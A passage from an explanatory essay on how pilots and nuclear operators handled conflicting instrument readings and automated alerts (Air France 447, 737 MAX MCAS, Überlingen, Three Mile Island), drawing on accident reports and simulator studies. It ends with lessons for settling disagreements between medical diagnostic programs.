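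The pilots had noticed the error, but they also had to recognise that they needed the unreliable-airspeed procedure. A plane with a known nose angle and engine power flies at a predictable speed, so pilots can manage without the speed indicators for a while. The A321 crew checked their airspeed this way. On Air France 447, neither co-pilot called for the procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. One of them raised the nose, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled.

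The displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the plane was close to stalling. It hit the ocean about three and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds had become too low for the system to treat as valid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

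The BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012) describes a sequence of events that began with inconsistent speed readings and included control inputs that destabilised the plane and the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure. The co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

### One faulty sensor and many alerts on the 737 MAX

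The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors. Its MCAS software, which automatically lowered the nose when the angle seemed too high, could act on a reading from either one. One faulty sensor could therefore trigger it even when the other gave a different reading. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, the software waited five seconds and lowered the nose again.

Three crews faced this fault on two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board compared the crews in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), using preliminary accident reports.

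| Flight | Gap between sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, then left it off | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it on again | 157 people died |

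On all three flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. These alerts had the same cause as the nose-down movements, but they directed the pilots to other checklists. The pilots had to infer that the urgent problem was the trim and choose the procedure for it. The captain who landed safely in effect tested this when he turned the trim back on and the problem returned almost immediately.

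The Ethiopian crew also found the right switches, but detecting the error was not enough to correct it. The plane was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Based on the recorded data, they apparently restored the electric trim about half a minute before impact, which allowed the software to act again. Four months earlier, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had required an expanded procedure in which crews were to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight.

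Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted trim movement and counter it. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the shaking column or the disagreement alerts, so they couldn't show whether pilots would recognise the trim problem while those warnings were also active. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments cover every alert a fault can set off, and that aircraft have tools to show pilots which action comes first. It also said that design, training and pilots' previous experience affect how crews respond, so the alerts alone do not explain the accidents.

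### When a controller and a collision-avoidance system disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision is imminent, gives the two crews coordinated instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* sets out the final minute:

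| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 19 | The controller reports the 757 on the Tupolev's right, though it is approaching from the left |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS called for a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The 757's crew also descended, as their TCAS instructed. The collision killed all 71 people on the two planes.

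The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to decide whether to trust the controller or TCAS, and they had already begun to follow the controller when the TCAS instruction arrived. Their manual gave priority to the controller. The 757 operator's manual gave priority to TCAS, and the manufacturer's guide was ambiguous. Each crew followed its training, and their combined actions led to a fatal collision.

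Other safeguards had also failed. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephone line. Controllers at a neighbouring centre saw the danger and tried to call him, but could not get through.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, strengthened its procedures for TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, from 27 November 2003. Pilots should follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, and should not manoeuvre the opposite way, even if a controller tells them to. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that, according to Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, avoiding the ground and other fundamentals still come first.

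TCAS gives these instructions only when normal separation has already broken down, possibly because of the controller's own mistake, so the rule doesn't depend on TCAS being right more often than controllers in general. TCAS also coordinates the two planes, which works only if both crews follow its instructions. A controller who doesn't know those instructions can undo the coordination by giving one that would otherwise be sensible.

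A similar conflict had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other plane followed its own TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots could see each other's planes and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

### Rival diagnoses at Three Mile Island

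During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the instruments could suggest opposite diagnoses even when all of them were accurate. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, describes how the readings diverged within 48 seconds. Pressure in the cooling system kept falling, which suggested a leak, but the rising water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure, suggested too much water. The reactor was in fact losing water through the open valve at the top of the pressurizer, and the level rose because water moved up into the tank on its way out.

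The operators trusted the water level reading. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), their training had conditioned them to keep the level within limits, and they feared that the system was filling completely. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the reactor core uncovered for long periods. If they had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage despite the open valve.

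The reactor's operators had more than two hours before anyone closed off the leak, far longer than any of the pilots who crashed had. But they needed an explanation that fitted both readings, and nobody had given them one. In April 1978, an engineer at another utility had sent the reactor's manufacturer a report asking how operators might respond to this combination of rising water and falling pressure. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never alerted the plants that used its reactors. The President's Commission accepted that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but did not regard operator error as the fundamental cause.

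### Evidence from simulators

Accident reports can't show how often people handle a conflict well, because successes attract less attention. Investigators might never have examined the first Lion Air crew's flight if the plane had not crashed on its next one. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a Eurocontrol safety bulletin, describes seven encounters in which TCAS gave instructions. In five, the crew's inadequate response reduced safety, and in two an accurate response greatly improved it. But the cases were chosen to teach pilots to follow TCAS, so they don't show how often crews respond inadequately.

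In a study published in 1998 by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator in which an automated message falsely reported an engine fire. The engine's other indications were normal, so evidence against the message was available, but the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Many later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. Conflicting readings don't help people catch an error if they act on the most prominent one without checking the rest.

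For a 1994 study, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis designed two kinds of simulated nuclear plant emergency that were hard to diagnose and that the written procedures did not fully cover. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part, in 38 runs altogether. In a number of runs, crews coped with gaps in the procedures by working out for themselves what was happening in the plant.

Neither experiment compared people who saw conflicting readings with people who saw only the wrong one, so neither shows whether the conflict helped.

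### What helps people resolve a conflict

Crews who came through safely had some advantage beyond seeing the conflicting readings. The A321 crew had nearly an hour and expert help, the first Lion Air captain could test the trim switches, and the pilots in Japan could see the other plane. But no such advantage was enough by itself. Accidents still happened at Perpignan, where the crew missed a message based on independent data; on the Ethiopian flight, where the crew had a published procedure; and at Three Mile Island, where the operators had time.

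A conflict between two diagnostic programs is therefore more useful if the doctor has a way to settle it. A third program trained on the same records may make the same mistakes, just as another sensor rinsed with the same water may fail in the same way. Examining the patient's legs or ordering a scan provides a different kind of evidence.

A procedure can also help when users don't know which source is wrong. A hospital could require a test for a clot whenever either program suggested one, just as Airbus told pilots to switch off two units without first finding out which sensors had frozen. Some of the tests would be unnecessary, and the hospital can use the break-even rule to weigh them against the clots that doctors would otherwise miss.

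A rule of precedence, such as always following TCAS, suits decisions that people must make in seconds or coordinate with others. But it reduces two answers to a single recommendation, so nobody catches the preferred source's mistakes. Tools that tell pilots which alert to act on first carry a similar risk. On the A321, the fault message reported a fault in the only sensor that was working.
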